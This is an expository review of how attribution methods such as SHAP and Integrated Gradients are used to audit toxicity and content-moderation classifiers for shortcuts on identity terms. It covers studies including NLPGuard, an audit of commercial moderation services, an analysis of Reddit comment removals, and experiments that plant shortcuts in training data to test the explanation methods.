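When a rule covers several words, a list of single words splits the evidence for it across separate entries. One way to combine the evidence is to group words with similar meanings and average over each group, as Hartmann and colleagues did for commercial services. Rare words and variant spellings then carry more weight together than alone. But averaging can hide differences within a group. For example, an average over words for sexual orientation would combine "queer" and "heterosexual", which had opposite associations with toxicity in the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues.

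Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, instead used a clustering algorithm to group similar posts, representing each post by its five most important words and their attributions. To test the method, they planted a rule in a set of film reviews so that two made-up words appearing together determined the label. One cluster contained all 227 reviews with the pair and no others. Averaging the attributions for each made-up word separately would not have shown that the rule needed both.

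They also clustered the 487 Wikipedia test comments that mention "gay". Some clusters held comments labelled non-toxic in which words such as "homosexual", "sexuality" and "LGBT" were important along with "gay". A single average would have combined these comments with the insults. However, the method depends on good attributions. In a test on film reviews that state a numerical rating, it worked with one gradient-based method but poorly with Integrated Gradients.

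Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, choose a small set of features jointly instead of ranking them one by one. They look for the set K that maximises the probability that two random inputs that agree on K get the same decision. Their algorithm can find combinations that a step-by-step search misses, but the theory assumes that features vary independently, which is not true of words in a post.

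### A worked audit: NLPGuard

In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed the procedure from attributions to a retrained model. They ran Detoxify's original model, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia comments, on 153,164 test comments, and it flagged 36,148 as toxic. They applied Integrated Gradients to the flagged comments, summed each word's attributions and divided the total by the word's frequency so that rare but important words would also appear.

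To decide how long the list should be, they removed the top 50 words from the test comments, then the top 100, and so on up to 700. Each time, they measured the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the model flags. The score fell markedly over the first 250 words and more slowly after about 400. They kept the top 400, about a tenth of the ranked words.

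They repeated the work with SHAP, and 307 of its top 400 words matched those from Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients lowered the F1 score more at first, but the two methods converged at around 400 words. Each explanation took about 0.2 seconds with Integrated Gradients and about 30 seconds with SHAP. On a single graphics processor, explaining all the flagged comments would take about two hours with Integrated Gradients and about twelve and a half days with SHAP.

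The next step was to find the words that refer to a protected attribute, such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Greco and colleagues took nine categories from the UK's Equality Act 2010 and compared several ways of labelling the list:

| Who labelled the 400 words | Words labelled as protected attributes |
|---|---|
| Paid crowdworkers | 108 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 93 |
| First expert | 72 |
| Second expert | 66 |
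| Fixed dictionary of 51 terms | 9 |

The dictionary, taken from earlier research on bias, would have missed most of what the experts found. An audit that starts from a ready-made list of identity terms can therefore overlook much of the relevant vocabulary. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled indirect references, such as "headscarf" for religion. Greco and colleagues used the model's count for their headline figure of 23 per cent, but the experts' counts would have given 17 or 18 per cent.

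Neither figure measures how much of the list is wrong, because the labellers had to say what a word refers to. A racial slur refers to race as clearly as "Black" does, but a policy against hate gives a classifier good reason to react to the slur. The list also draws only on flagged comments, so a word that is harmless in thousands of comments that passed can still rank high because of its attributions in a few that were flagged. Words that help harmful comments pass have little chance to appear, so the list is better suited to studying over-moderation than under-moderation.

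### Retraining without the listed words

Greco and colleagues then changed the training data in five ways, using the 93 words that GPT-3.5-Turbo had labelled. They retrained the model each time and repeated the audit.

| Change to the training data | Protected words in the new top 400 | Of these, on the old list | New | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93 | | | 81.5 |
| Remove every comment with such a word | 37 | 16 | 21 | 81.6 |
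| Remove only the words | 40 | 21 | 19 | 82.8 |
| Replace each word with a similar one | 56 | 36 | 20 | 81.2 |
| Add versions with five similar words | 80 | 50 | 30 | 78.3 |
| Replace each word with a broader term | 51 | 32 | 19 | 81.2 |

Removing the comments, about 6,000 of the 159,571 training examples, cut the list from 93 words to 37 without lowering macro-F1. But 21 of those 37 words were not on the original list.

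Many of the 21 new protected words could be words that the original model already used but that ranked just below the top 400. The list always has 400 places, and 77 of the old protected words had dropped out. If protected words filled those places at the original rate of 23 per cent, about 18 of the replacements would be protected. The new words therefore do not prove that the model replaced one shortcut with another.

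That explanation does not fit a second experiment, on a sentiment classifier for tweets and Reddit comments about India's 2019 election. Before the repair, 16 of the 200 most negative words were protected attributes. After Greco and colleagues removed these words from the negative training examples, the list still contained 16 protected attributes, 14 of them new. At the original rate of 8 per cent, only about one of the 14 protected attributes that dropped off the list would have been replaced by another. The model may have begun relying on related words. Rankings of rare words may also change considerably from one training run to the next. Greco and colleagues did not report retraining the model on unchanged data, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

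In the toxicity model, 16 words still ranked among the 400 strongest signals of toxicity after retraining, even though the retraining data were meant to contain no comments with any of them. BERT had already learned from a large body of other text, and it represents words of similar meaning in similar ways. A word can therefore get a high score because related words remain in the data.

Deleting a word also leaves the surrounding words in place. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, faced this problem with a model that used surgeons' notes to predict whether a patient would go home the next day. They used SHAP to find words that gave the answer away, masked them and retrained the model. In "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", they masked "tomorrow", but "home" still points to the answer. They warn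 that a model may infer masked words from context, so masking weakens the shortcut but doesn't reliably remove it.

Removal also takes away a word's harmless uses along with its toxic ones, so the model gets no counterexamples like the harmless passages that Dixon and colleagues added. Greco and colleagues judged fairness by the number of protected words on the list. They observed fewer false positives overall after removal, but a shorter list does not show whether harmless comments about a particular group now pass as often as other harmless comments.

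Their repair also does not distinguish between senses of a word, so it removes "black" whether the word describes a person or a desk. When they gave the language model up to ten example sentences for each word, its labels overlapped by only 75 per cent with those it had given the words alone.

### What the average discards

Averaging a word's Shapley values across posts hides how they depend on the other words present. In the invented classifier used earlier to compare explanation methods, the identity term A has a Shapley value of 0.40 in a post without the insult B and 0.25 in a post with it. If half the posts with A also contain B, A's mean is 0.325. A classifier that added 0.325 for A whether or not B was present would have the same entry on the list. The mean also changes with the collection of posts, even when the classifier stays the same. It is 0.28 if 80 per cent of the posts with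 A contain B, and 0.37 if 20 per cent do. When Greco and colleagues applied the same Detoxify model to reviews of employers, 76 of the top 400 words were protected attributes instead of 93.

These formulas also discard each word's position in the post, so "the Muslim insulted the critic" and "the critic insulted the Muslim" contribute to the same entries. An entry for "not" averages over everything the word negated.

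The length of a post affects the Shapley values of its words, but the final list doesn't show length. Because the values add up to the rise in the score, a rise of 0.90 averages 0.18 per word in a post of five words and 0.018 in a post of fifty. Mor and colleagues limited their texts to 200 characters because single words had less influence in longer texts and the lists became less meaningful. In a collection of mixed lengths, words that tend to occur in short posts can get higher averages for that reason alone. Toxic comments on Wikipedia tend to be short, so words typical of them can rank higher on the list even if the classifier gives those words no special weight.

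## Which shortcuts have such audits found?

Auditors most often report that classifiers give too much weight to the names of social groups. This is partly because most explanation-based audits of toxicity classifiers concentrate on identity terms and demographic attributes, as Dhara and Sheth observe. Auditors who examined a wider vocabulary have also found that some positive words lower the scores of hateful posts, and that some classifiers flag harmless comments for mentioning a forum's moderators.

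### Error rates at five commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries in 2024 to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They audited the services by comparing error rates, swapping identity terms and aggregating SHAP values. They ran the first two experiments in both spring and summer, with consistent results.

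The texts came from ToxiGen, Civil Comments, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of posts that often express stereotypes without slurs. Roughly half the texts in each set were toxic. Each service returns scores for several categories, so the researchers picked the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score. The table gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate, in per cent.

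| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7 / 52 | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 |
| Google | 39 / 36 | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 |
| Microsoft | 16 / 64 | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 |
| OpenAI | 6 / 33 | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 |
| Perspective | 1 / 75 | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 |

(OpenAI's 33 per cent on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. The accuracy and F1 score that the audit reports for the same test imply about 54 per cent.)

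On the ToxiGen dataset, where most toxic sentences contain no slur, Perspective flagged almost no benign sentences but missed three quarters of the toxic ones. On the HateXplain dataset, whose acceptable and hateful posts were both collected by keyword search, every service flagged at least 41 per cent of the acceptable posts. Classifiers that depend heavily on particular words would produce this pattern.

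Perspective did best on Civil Comments, a dataset from its own maker, Jigsaw, with an AUC of 0.97. Its AUC was 0.83 on ToxiGen, 0.74 on SBIC and 0.70 on HateXplain. Jigsaw's documentation reports 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out data, so a customer who relied on those figures would have expected much better results on the other three datasets.

Results for some groups were far worse than these averages. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 benign ones. Most services often missed hateful posts about people with disabilities.

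### Swapping one identity term for another

Error rates can differ between groups because some labels are wrong, or because the posts about one group are harder to judge. To avoid both problems, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the identity term in a sentence. They replaced a term for a marginalised group with one for the corresponding dominant group and calculated

swap score = f(sentence with dominant term) − f(sentence with marginalised term).

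A negative result means the sentence scored higher with the marginalised term. "Being Muslim is fun" averaged 0.42 across the services and "Being Christian is fun" averaged 0.36, so the result is −0.06. The researchers made 25,738 such pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores at every service and in every sample. The mean swap score was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". A rise of 0.24 is enough to move a harmless post from 0.30 past a threshold of 0.5. Amazon's service had the strongest bias overall, against terms for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's had the least. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than their "white" counterparts.

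The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, where other words have often already pushed the score close to its maximum. Amazon's bias against terms for Muslims and Jews disappeared in hateful text, so an auditor who tested only hateful sentences would have missed it.

Some of the pairs differ in more than the group they name. "Latino" became "white man", which adds a word, and "Arabic" became "Christian", which replaces an ethnic or linguistic term with a religious one. A swap also measures only the difference between two terms. If a classifier raises the score by the same amount for "Muslim" and "Christian", the swap score is zero, yet the classifier may still flag harmless posts about either religion.

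This could explain why Google's service often flagged harmless texts about Muslims even though the swaps revealed no large bias against them. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" were responsible, but "Islam" was also one of the swapped terms, paired with "Christianity". Google's service scores sixteen categories, including "Religion & belief", "Finance" and "Firearms & weapons", and the words that most inflated its scores included "Christians", "Mormon", "Hindu", "tax" and "weapon". If the researchers' highest score sometimes came from such a category, the service may have detected a topic correctly, and the error would be in treating that topic as hate.

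The HateXplain posts used for the swaps suggest that the bias against identity terms could come from imbalanced training data. Annotators had labelled 85 per cent of the sentences with neutral identity terms as hateful, and 97 per cent of those with terms relating to Muslims, partly because the posts were collected through keyword searches. Hartmann and colleagues infer that the services' training data had a similar imbalance, but they could not check this.

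### Which words raised and lowered the scores

For the third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, with a mask token as the baseline, to find the words behind the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. They explained only the posts that a service had misclassified, to save queries, but still needed more than a million.

They then grouped tokens by cosine similarity, which for two embeddings u and v is

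cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, which usually indicates related meanings. The DBSCAN algorithm linked tokens using a similarity threshold of 0.9, so "woman", "women" and "female" could form one cluster. DBSCAN can build a cluster from a chain of neighbours, so the similarity between words at opposite ends may be below 0.9. The researchers averaged the Shapley values in each cluster and ranked the clusters separately for false positives and false negatives.

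The table gives the five leading clusters for ToxiGen, each represented by one token. The fragments are pieces of words.

| Service | Raised the scores of benign sentences | Lowered the scores of hateful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | dumb, asshole, homosexuality, caucasian, rites | steel, waiting, brave, play, psychology |
| Google | weapon, mormon, drunk, hindu, bullying | lucky, chapter, playing, character, openend |
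| Microsoft | dumb, crap, child, breast, holy | ist, ple, unce, health, episode |
| OpenAI | gay, kill, chinese, muslim, christians | lucky, between, send, health, natural |
| Perspective | terrorist, a racial slur, queer, black, are | sau, lucky, define, protect, greatest |

Names of social groups take ten of the 25 places in the middle column, and insults and words about violence take many of the others. Identity terms can make up a larger share of a longer list, as they did at Google, where they accounted for 26 of the first 50 clusters. This share is not comparable with the 23 per cent that Greco and colleagues found for Detoxify, because their list drew on all flagged comments, including comments that were flagged correctly. In the HateXplain lists, "gay" was among the top five at Google, Microsoft and Perspective.

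Among the hateful sentences that the services let through, "lucky" was a leading cluster at three services, and "brave", "health" and "greatest" also appeared. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services gave too much weight to positive words and failed to detect the implied insult. In the HateXplain lists, general words such as "history", "door" and "season" dominated instead.

Because the researchers explained only errors, the lists do not show how the services treat these words in general. Suppose a word occurs in 1,000 acceptable posts. In 900 of them it adds 0.05 to the score and the post passes, and in the other 100 it adds 0.40 and the service flags the post. A list based on false positives would give this word 0.40, the same as a word that adds 0.40 every time, although the first word's average over all 1,000 posts is 0.085. Without correct decisions, the lists also cannot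 show how often "lucky" lowers the score of a friendly post that should pass.

Some lists also rest on very few texts. Perspective flagged 1.2 per cent of roughly 3,900 benign ToxiGen sentences, or about 47, so a few unusual sentences could put a common word like "are" in Perspective's top five. Averaging within clusters favours rare words, which may be why "steel" and HateXplain's "penguin" rank so high.

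The evidence is strongest for identity terms, especially "gay", because the swaps measured its effect in sentences that the researchers had not chosen for being misclassified. No comparable experiment supports the claim about positive words. To test it, an auditor could replace "lucky" with a neutral word in both hateful and friendly sentences and record the change in score.

### What kinds of posts the services got wrong

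Two of the researchers also sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives by hand. The table shows the percentage of each service's sampled false negatives in each category. It omits less common categories, such as negation and unusual spelling.

| Kind of false negative | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate, such as sarcasm | 23 | 24 | 28 | 19 | 24 |
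| Hate phrased like a neutral description | 21 | 19 | 22 | 15 | 20 |
| Paraphrased target | 15 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Positive terms | 4 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Coder unsure or found no hate | 25 | 29 | 19 | 30 | 23 |

The posts with a paraphrased target refer to a group by a new or indirect name that the service apparently does not recognise. Missing these posts is the opposite error to flagging harmless posts that contain identity terms.

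The shares describe the errors in these datasets and would change with a different mix of posts. ToxiGen consists largely of implicit hate, so implicit hate was bound to be common among the misses. A service's share also doesn't show how many posts it missed. Amazon and Perspective have nearly the same share for implicit hate, but Perspective missed 75 per cent of the toxic ToxiGen sentences and Amazon missed 52 per cent.

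The most common categories of false positives differed by service. Neutral sentences that mention a group made up 27 per cent of Microsoft's false positives but only 6 per cent of Perspective's. Descriptions of hateful topics made up 35 per cent of Google's. Perspective's largest category, at 23 per cent, was slurs and swear words in posts that were not hateful. Between 6 and 9 per cent of each service's false positives were counter-speech, in which people quote or refer to hate to condemn it.

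The coders judged 13 per cent of Perspective's sampled false positives to be hateful, so the dataset's labels for those posts were probably wrong. Agreement between the coders was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure excludes posts that one coder had marked as unsure.

The hand-sorting is also not independent of the word lists, because the coders looked at each post's SHAP values when choosing a code. If SHAP highlighted only a group's name in an otherwise neutral sentence, they coded the error as a reaction to the name. If the SHAP values did not reflect how the classifier made its decisions, many of the codes would also be wrong.

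Microsoft and Jigsaw are each retiring one of the audited services. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will close it in March 2027. But at least one of the problems persists in newer systems. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services flagged reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on posts containing three slurs, which members of the communities concerned had labeled. None of the systems agreed reliably with those labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The moderation systems had no clear advantage over the general-purpose models.

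### An unwritten rule on Reddit

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) studied which expressions get a comment removed in different Reddit communities, or subreddits, without starting from a list of social groups. They began with 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits in 2016 and 2017, and added comments that had stayed up. For each subreddit, they built a dataset with equal numbers of removed and kept comments.

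Instead of averaging attributions over many posts, they trained a classifier that can score a phrase on its own. During training, the classifier, called PAT, receives each comment in two parts: a randomly chosen span and the rest of the comment, with a mask where the span was. It produces one pair of numbers for each part, for "removed" and "kept". Adding the pairs gives the prediction:

P = softmax(PAT(span) + PAT(rest)).

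The softmax function converts the two sums into probabilities. Because the parts contribute separately, the classifier has to learn how strongly each one points to removal. After training, the researchers could enter a single phrase and obtain

P(removed | phrase) = softmax(PAT(phrase)).

Removed and kept comments were equal in number, so a phrase scoring around 0.5 gives little indication of whether a comment was removed. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 60 subreddits and scored the same phrases with all of them. Averaging the scores of three-word windows gave an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for a BERT classifier that read whole comments. Short phrases therefore account for much, but not all, of what BERT could predict.

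The scores vary a lot between communities. "Russian" scored 0.96 in the politics subreddit and 0.56 on average, which Kim and colleagues attribute to users there accusing one another of being Russian spies. "San Francisco" and "Utah" scored high in the video game subreddit, which fits its strict rule against off-topic posts. Even the phrase "you are a" belongs to a group that averaged 0.64, presumably because an insult often follows it.

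Some of these patterns could not have been inferred from the written rules. Kim and colleagues found that, overall, GPT-4o predicted removals no better with a subreddit's rules than with only its name. In the fantasy football subreddit, the rules did help, raising GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.48, but BERT, trained on past removals, reached 0.82.

The clearest unwritten pattern involved the word "mod", short for moderator. Its score averaged 0.68 and exceeded 0.90 in 12 subreddits, but was 0.18 in one. To test whether the classifiers reacted to the word itself, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mention a "mod" without blaming or criticising them. Sixteen of the 60 classifiers flagged all 50 comments.

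A classifier that flags a neutral mention of moderators might have learned a shortcut, or it might be copying moderators who do not tolerate any discussion of their work. Kim and colleagues found that 34 per cent of subreddits had removed more than 80 per cent of the comments mentioning "mod", and 16 per cent had removed more than 90 per cent. They conclude on the project page for *Decoding the Rule Book* that "the moderators really are that strict".

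These removal rates come from the balanced datasets, however, and moderators remove only about 5 per cent of Reddit comments. If b is the share removed in a balanced dataset, the corresponding share on Reddit is

0.05b / [0.05b + 0.95(1 − b)].

For b = 0.90 this gives 32 per cent, and for b = 0.80, 17 per cent. This assumes that the 5 per cent applies to each subreddit, which is only roughly true. Moderators in the strictest communities removed comments mentioning "mod" several times as often as other comments, but they may still have left most of them up. A classifier that flags every such comment would therefore flag more of them than the moderators removed.

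The rates also combine complaints with neutral mentions. Suppose moderators remove nearly all complaints about themselves but leave questions such as "Can a mod pin this?" alone. If most comments with the word are complaints, a classifier can predict the labels well by flagging the word, which would be a shortcut. If moderators remove the neutral questions just as often, the classifier has copied an unwritten rule, and the moderators are departing from their published policy. To tell which is happening, someone would have to sort the real comments by tone and compare the removal rates. Adding neutral comments that moderators had kept could correct a shortcut, but if the classifier has copied an actual practice, the community must first decide whether it wants that practice.

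Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may instead have reacted to the unnatural style of the 50 machine-written test comments. They do not report testing the same comments without "mod", which would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the style.

### What an imitation reveals about the original

Hartmann and colleagues could send any sentence to the services they were auditing, but an auditor of government decisions usually has only a record of past ones. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate such decisions and then explained those models. The models predicted where tweets had been blocked, using English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia.

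Yadav and colleagues' two best models, each with about a billion parameters, reached F1 scores of around 93 out of 100. The researchers applied SHAP to one of them and listed the 20 most influential names and topics for each country. The list for Turkey included a television series called "After Daesh", and the list for India included "MSG", the name of a religious group. The hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court ranked high on the lists for Germany and France.

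Yadav and colleagues interpret these lists as evidence that censorship follows political and social events. The Kavanaugh entry could have a different cause. Their data come from *A Dataset of State-Censored Tweets* (2021), which reports that countries sometimes blocked selected tweets from an account and sometimes blocked the whole account. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025) counts 4,301 fully withheld accounts in that dataset. Every tweet from these accounts counts as censored, regardless of its content. If Germany blocked accounts for racist posts and their owners also argued about Kavanaugh, his name would predict censorship even though it wasn't the reason for the blocking.

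Several tweets in the data appear to have been withheld because their accounts were blocked. Russia withheld one that reads "In Brazil even the dogs are good at football", and Germany withheld "what is the sense of this lol". Nothing in either text suggests a reason. Moreover, GPT-4o, which was not trained on the dataset, was right only about half the time. The small models may have learned the subjects and style of particular accounts, which GPT-4o had no chance to learn. If tweets from the same accounts appeared in both the training and test data, the high F1 scores would partly measure how well the models recognised those accounts.

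Yadav and colleagues say that censorship appears predictable but "remains largely unexplained". A high F1 score shows that the text of a tweet contains information about the decision, but not that the decision-maker used that information. Two systems can agree on every recorded post and still rely on different words if those words nearly always occur together. They would disagree only on posts where some of the words appear without the others, and the record may contain few such posts.

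SHAP can therefore show which words the imitation uses. Those words may also have influenced the original decisions, but testing that requires evidence from the original system. An auditor with query access can submit pairs of texts that differ only in the word being tested. An auditor with only a record of past decisions can look at accounts where a country blocked only some tweets, and compare those tweets with the visible ones. If tweets about Kavanaugh were no more likely to be withheld than other tweets from the same accounts, his name probably appeared on SHAP's list because of who was writing about him.

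## Does the word list name what the classifier really uses?

The classifier may hardly use the words at the top of an aggregated list. A list can only be as faithful as the attributions behind it, and people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations. Suppose a classifier flags a comment that calls a gay man an idiot, mostly because of the word "gay". If an explanation method wrongly highlights "idiot", a moderator will find the explanation convincing, because that is the word a person would object to. An explanation that highlights "gay" would look worse to the moderator even though it is more faithful.

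To check whether an explanation method finds the words a classifier really uses, researchers need a classifier whose rule they already know. Comparing methods is not enough. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives the example of a film review in which one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, LIME ranked it as the least important and Integrated Gradients put it in between. Even when two methods largely agree, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients did in NLPGuard, they may share an error.

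### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues at Google, who wrote *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, obtained such classifiers by planting rules in the training data. They copied texts from a real dataset, inserted made-up tokens into the copies and labelled each copy according to the tokens, whatever the text said. The copies made the dataset 20 per cent larger. They planted three kinds of rule:

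- Single token: one marker means that the text is toxic, and another means that it is acceptable.
- Token in context: the markers determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both markers are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the last two rules, they also put single tokens from the rule into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that no token predicted the label by itself.

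Two checks confirmed that the models had learned the rules. Models trained on the planted data were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time on new texts labelled by the rule. Models trained on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time on the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. On ordinary test texts, planting a rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points at most, so a developer who looked only at test accuracy would not have noticed the rule.

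A faithful method should rank the planted tokens above all others. If a rule involves *k* tokens, the precision for one text is

(number of planted tokens among the *k* highest-ranked tokens) / *k*,

and the researchers averaged this over the test texts. One of their three datasets consisted of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the results on it for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence.

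| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
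| LIME, 3,000 variants | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

(The placeholder is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. Both versions of Integrated Gradients explain the logit.)

No method did well in every case. Gradient length, which keeps only the size of the gradient, was nearly perfect for BERT and poor for the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding had the opposite result. A method that found single tokens reliably could still miss one token of a two-token rule, as LIME often did.

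Small changes in settings also affected the results. When Bastings and colleagues used Integrated Gradients with the mask baseline to explain BERT's score instead of its logit, precision for a single token fell from 0.69 to 0.28. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of measuring its length put the planted token at rank 43 or lower on average. LIME improved markedly when the number of variants rose from 100 to 1,000, but little after that.

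These results would favour gradient length for an audit of a BERT classifier. But gradient length has no sign, so it cannot separate words that raise a toxicity score from words that lower it. Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP to make that distinction. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, and each of their results comes from a single training run.

They also scored explanations of single texts, not aggregated lists. A planted word that ranks first in 41 per cent of the comments that contain it may still have a high enough average attribution to appear near the top of a list. Averaging can remove random errors, but not an error that a method makes in most texts. The planted rules were also unusually easy to find, because the tokens were new to the model and predicted the label perfectly. There is little reason to trust a method that misses such rules, and even one that finds them may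 miss a weaker rule about an ordinary word.

### Tracing a shortcut inside the model

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (*Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, 2025) planted a more natural shortcut and traced its effect through the model. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, always using one actor for positive reviews and another for negative ones. The model correctly classified 84 per cent of positive test reviews with their original actor's name, but only 54 per cent with the "negative" actor's name.

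Even a rare, imperfect shortcut affected the model. When the name appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review whose actor pointed to the wrong label. When the name appeared in only 0.1 per cent and matched its label 80 per cent of the time, accuracy still fell by four points. "Gay" occurred in 0.5 per cent of the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, so an identity term can easily be common enough for a model to learn such a shortcut.

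To find which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers ran it on a review with the actor's name and again with a neutral name of the same length. They then copied the internal values of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how the prediction changed. The largest changes came from a few attention heads in the last layers. An attention head copies information from one token's position to another's. These heads responded to the name and pushed the output towards a label before the model had processed the rest of the review.

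Their attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), uses this mechanism. It selects the heads that push the output most strongly towards one label and gives token *i* the score

HTA(i) = Σ A(i) × LD(i).

The sum runs over the selected heads. A(i) is the weight with which a head copies from token *i*, and LD(i) measures how much the copied information favours one label over the other.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, using two versions of each, one with the planted name and one with a random name. A good method should score the planted name higher than the random one. HTA and LIME separated the two groups of scores about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the groups, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It also needed one run of the model per text, compared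 with 3,000 for LIME.

The researchers then switched off the selected heads. After that, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. This result is stronger evidence than a high attribution because it shows that the shortcut depended on those heads.

The method requires the model's weights, so an auditor could try it on Llama Guard but not on a commercial service. Eshuijs and colleagues tested it only on actors' names. They warn that when a model uses the whole sentence, the information may collect at the last token, and HTA would then attribute the prediction to a full stop. The comparison also tested only whether a method could tell a planted name from a random one when the researchers already knew where to look.

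### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An auditor usually does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every image of one class carried a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They compared networks that had learned to rely on this signal with networks that had not.

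Gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the researchers measured how closely Integrated Gradients explanations resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical images, the similarity was 0.79 for networks that used the tag and 0.77 for those that did not. None of the methods handled the blur reliably.

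They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use. Some participants knew which signals to watch for. With gradient-based explanations, participants gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 and the sound network a 4, whether or not they knew the signals. Only participants who knew the signals and used a method that tests for a concept named in advance clearly rejected the faulty network.

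Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained a separate classifier to judge from an explanation whether the network behind it used a shortcut. It was right 72 to 83 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent, on gradient or perturbation heatmaps from networks not used in its training. However, its training required explanations from 70 networks with the shortcut and 70 without it, and an auditor who does not suspect a shortcut cannot assemble such examples.

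These results apply only partly to text. Adebayo and colleagues limit their findings to images and refer readers to Bastings and colleagues for text. A word is easier to recognise than a faint pattern in a heatmap, and a list can include words that nobody had thought of. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed "Posting" in their newsgroup classifier without having planted it. But a method can attribute a prediction to a word only in posts that contain it, so a sample without those posts cannot reveal the shortcut. The false alarms are also a concern for text, since a method may highlight a striking word even if the classifier doesn't use it.

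An auditor who finds a suspicious word can remove it and see whether the classifier's performance changes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, did this with a language model that used text reports from five analysis tools to predict whether immune receptors bind to protein fragments. They first searched the reports for strings that predicted the label. A simple classifier did no better than chance on the combined reports, but it reached an AUC of 0.64 on one tool's report alone, largely because of database identifiers in a file name. When they removed the identifiers, the language model's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.50, which is chance. Removing the protein fragments changed almost nothing. Combining the reports had diluted the signal, and a word list averaged over very different kinds of posts could hide a shortcut in the same way.

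### Enough for a flag, or needed for it?

Even a faithful attribution can fail to show how a word affects the decision. A word is sufficient if its presence is enough to get a text flagged, and necessary if the flag disappears without it. The invented post from the comparison of explanation methods scored 0.95 with an identity term A and an insult B, 0.45 with only A, and 0.85 with only B. At a threshold of 0.4, A is sufficient because it gets a post flagged by itself, but it is not necessary in this post because B would get the post flagged without it. At a threshold of 0.5, A is neither sufficient nor necessary. Its Shapley value is 0.25 at both thresholds.

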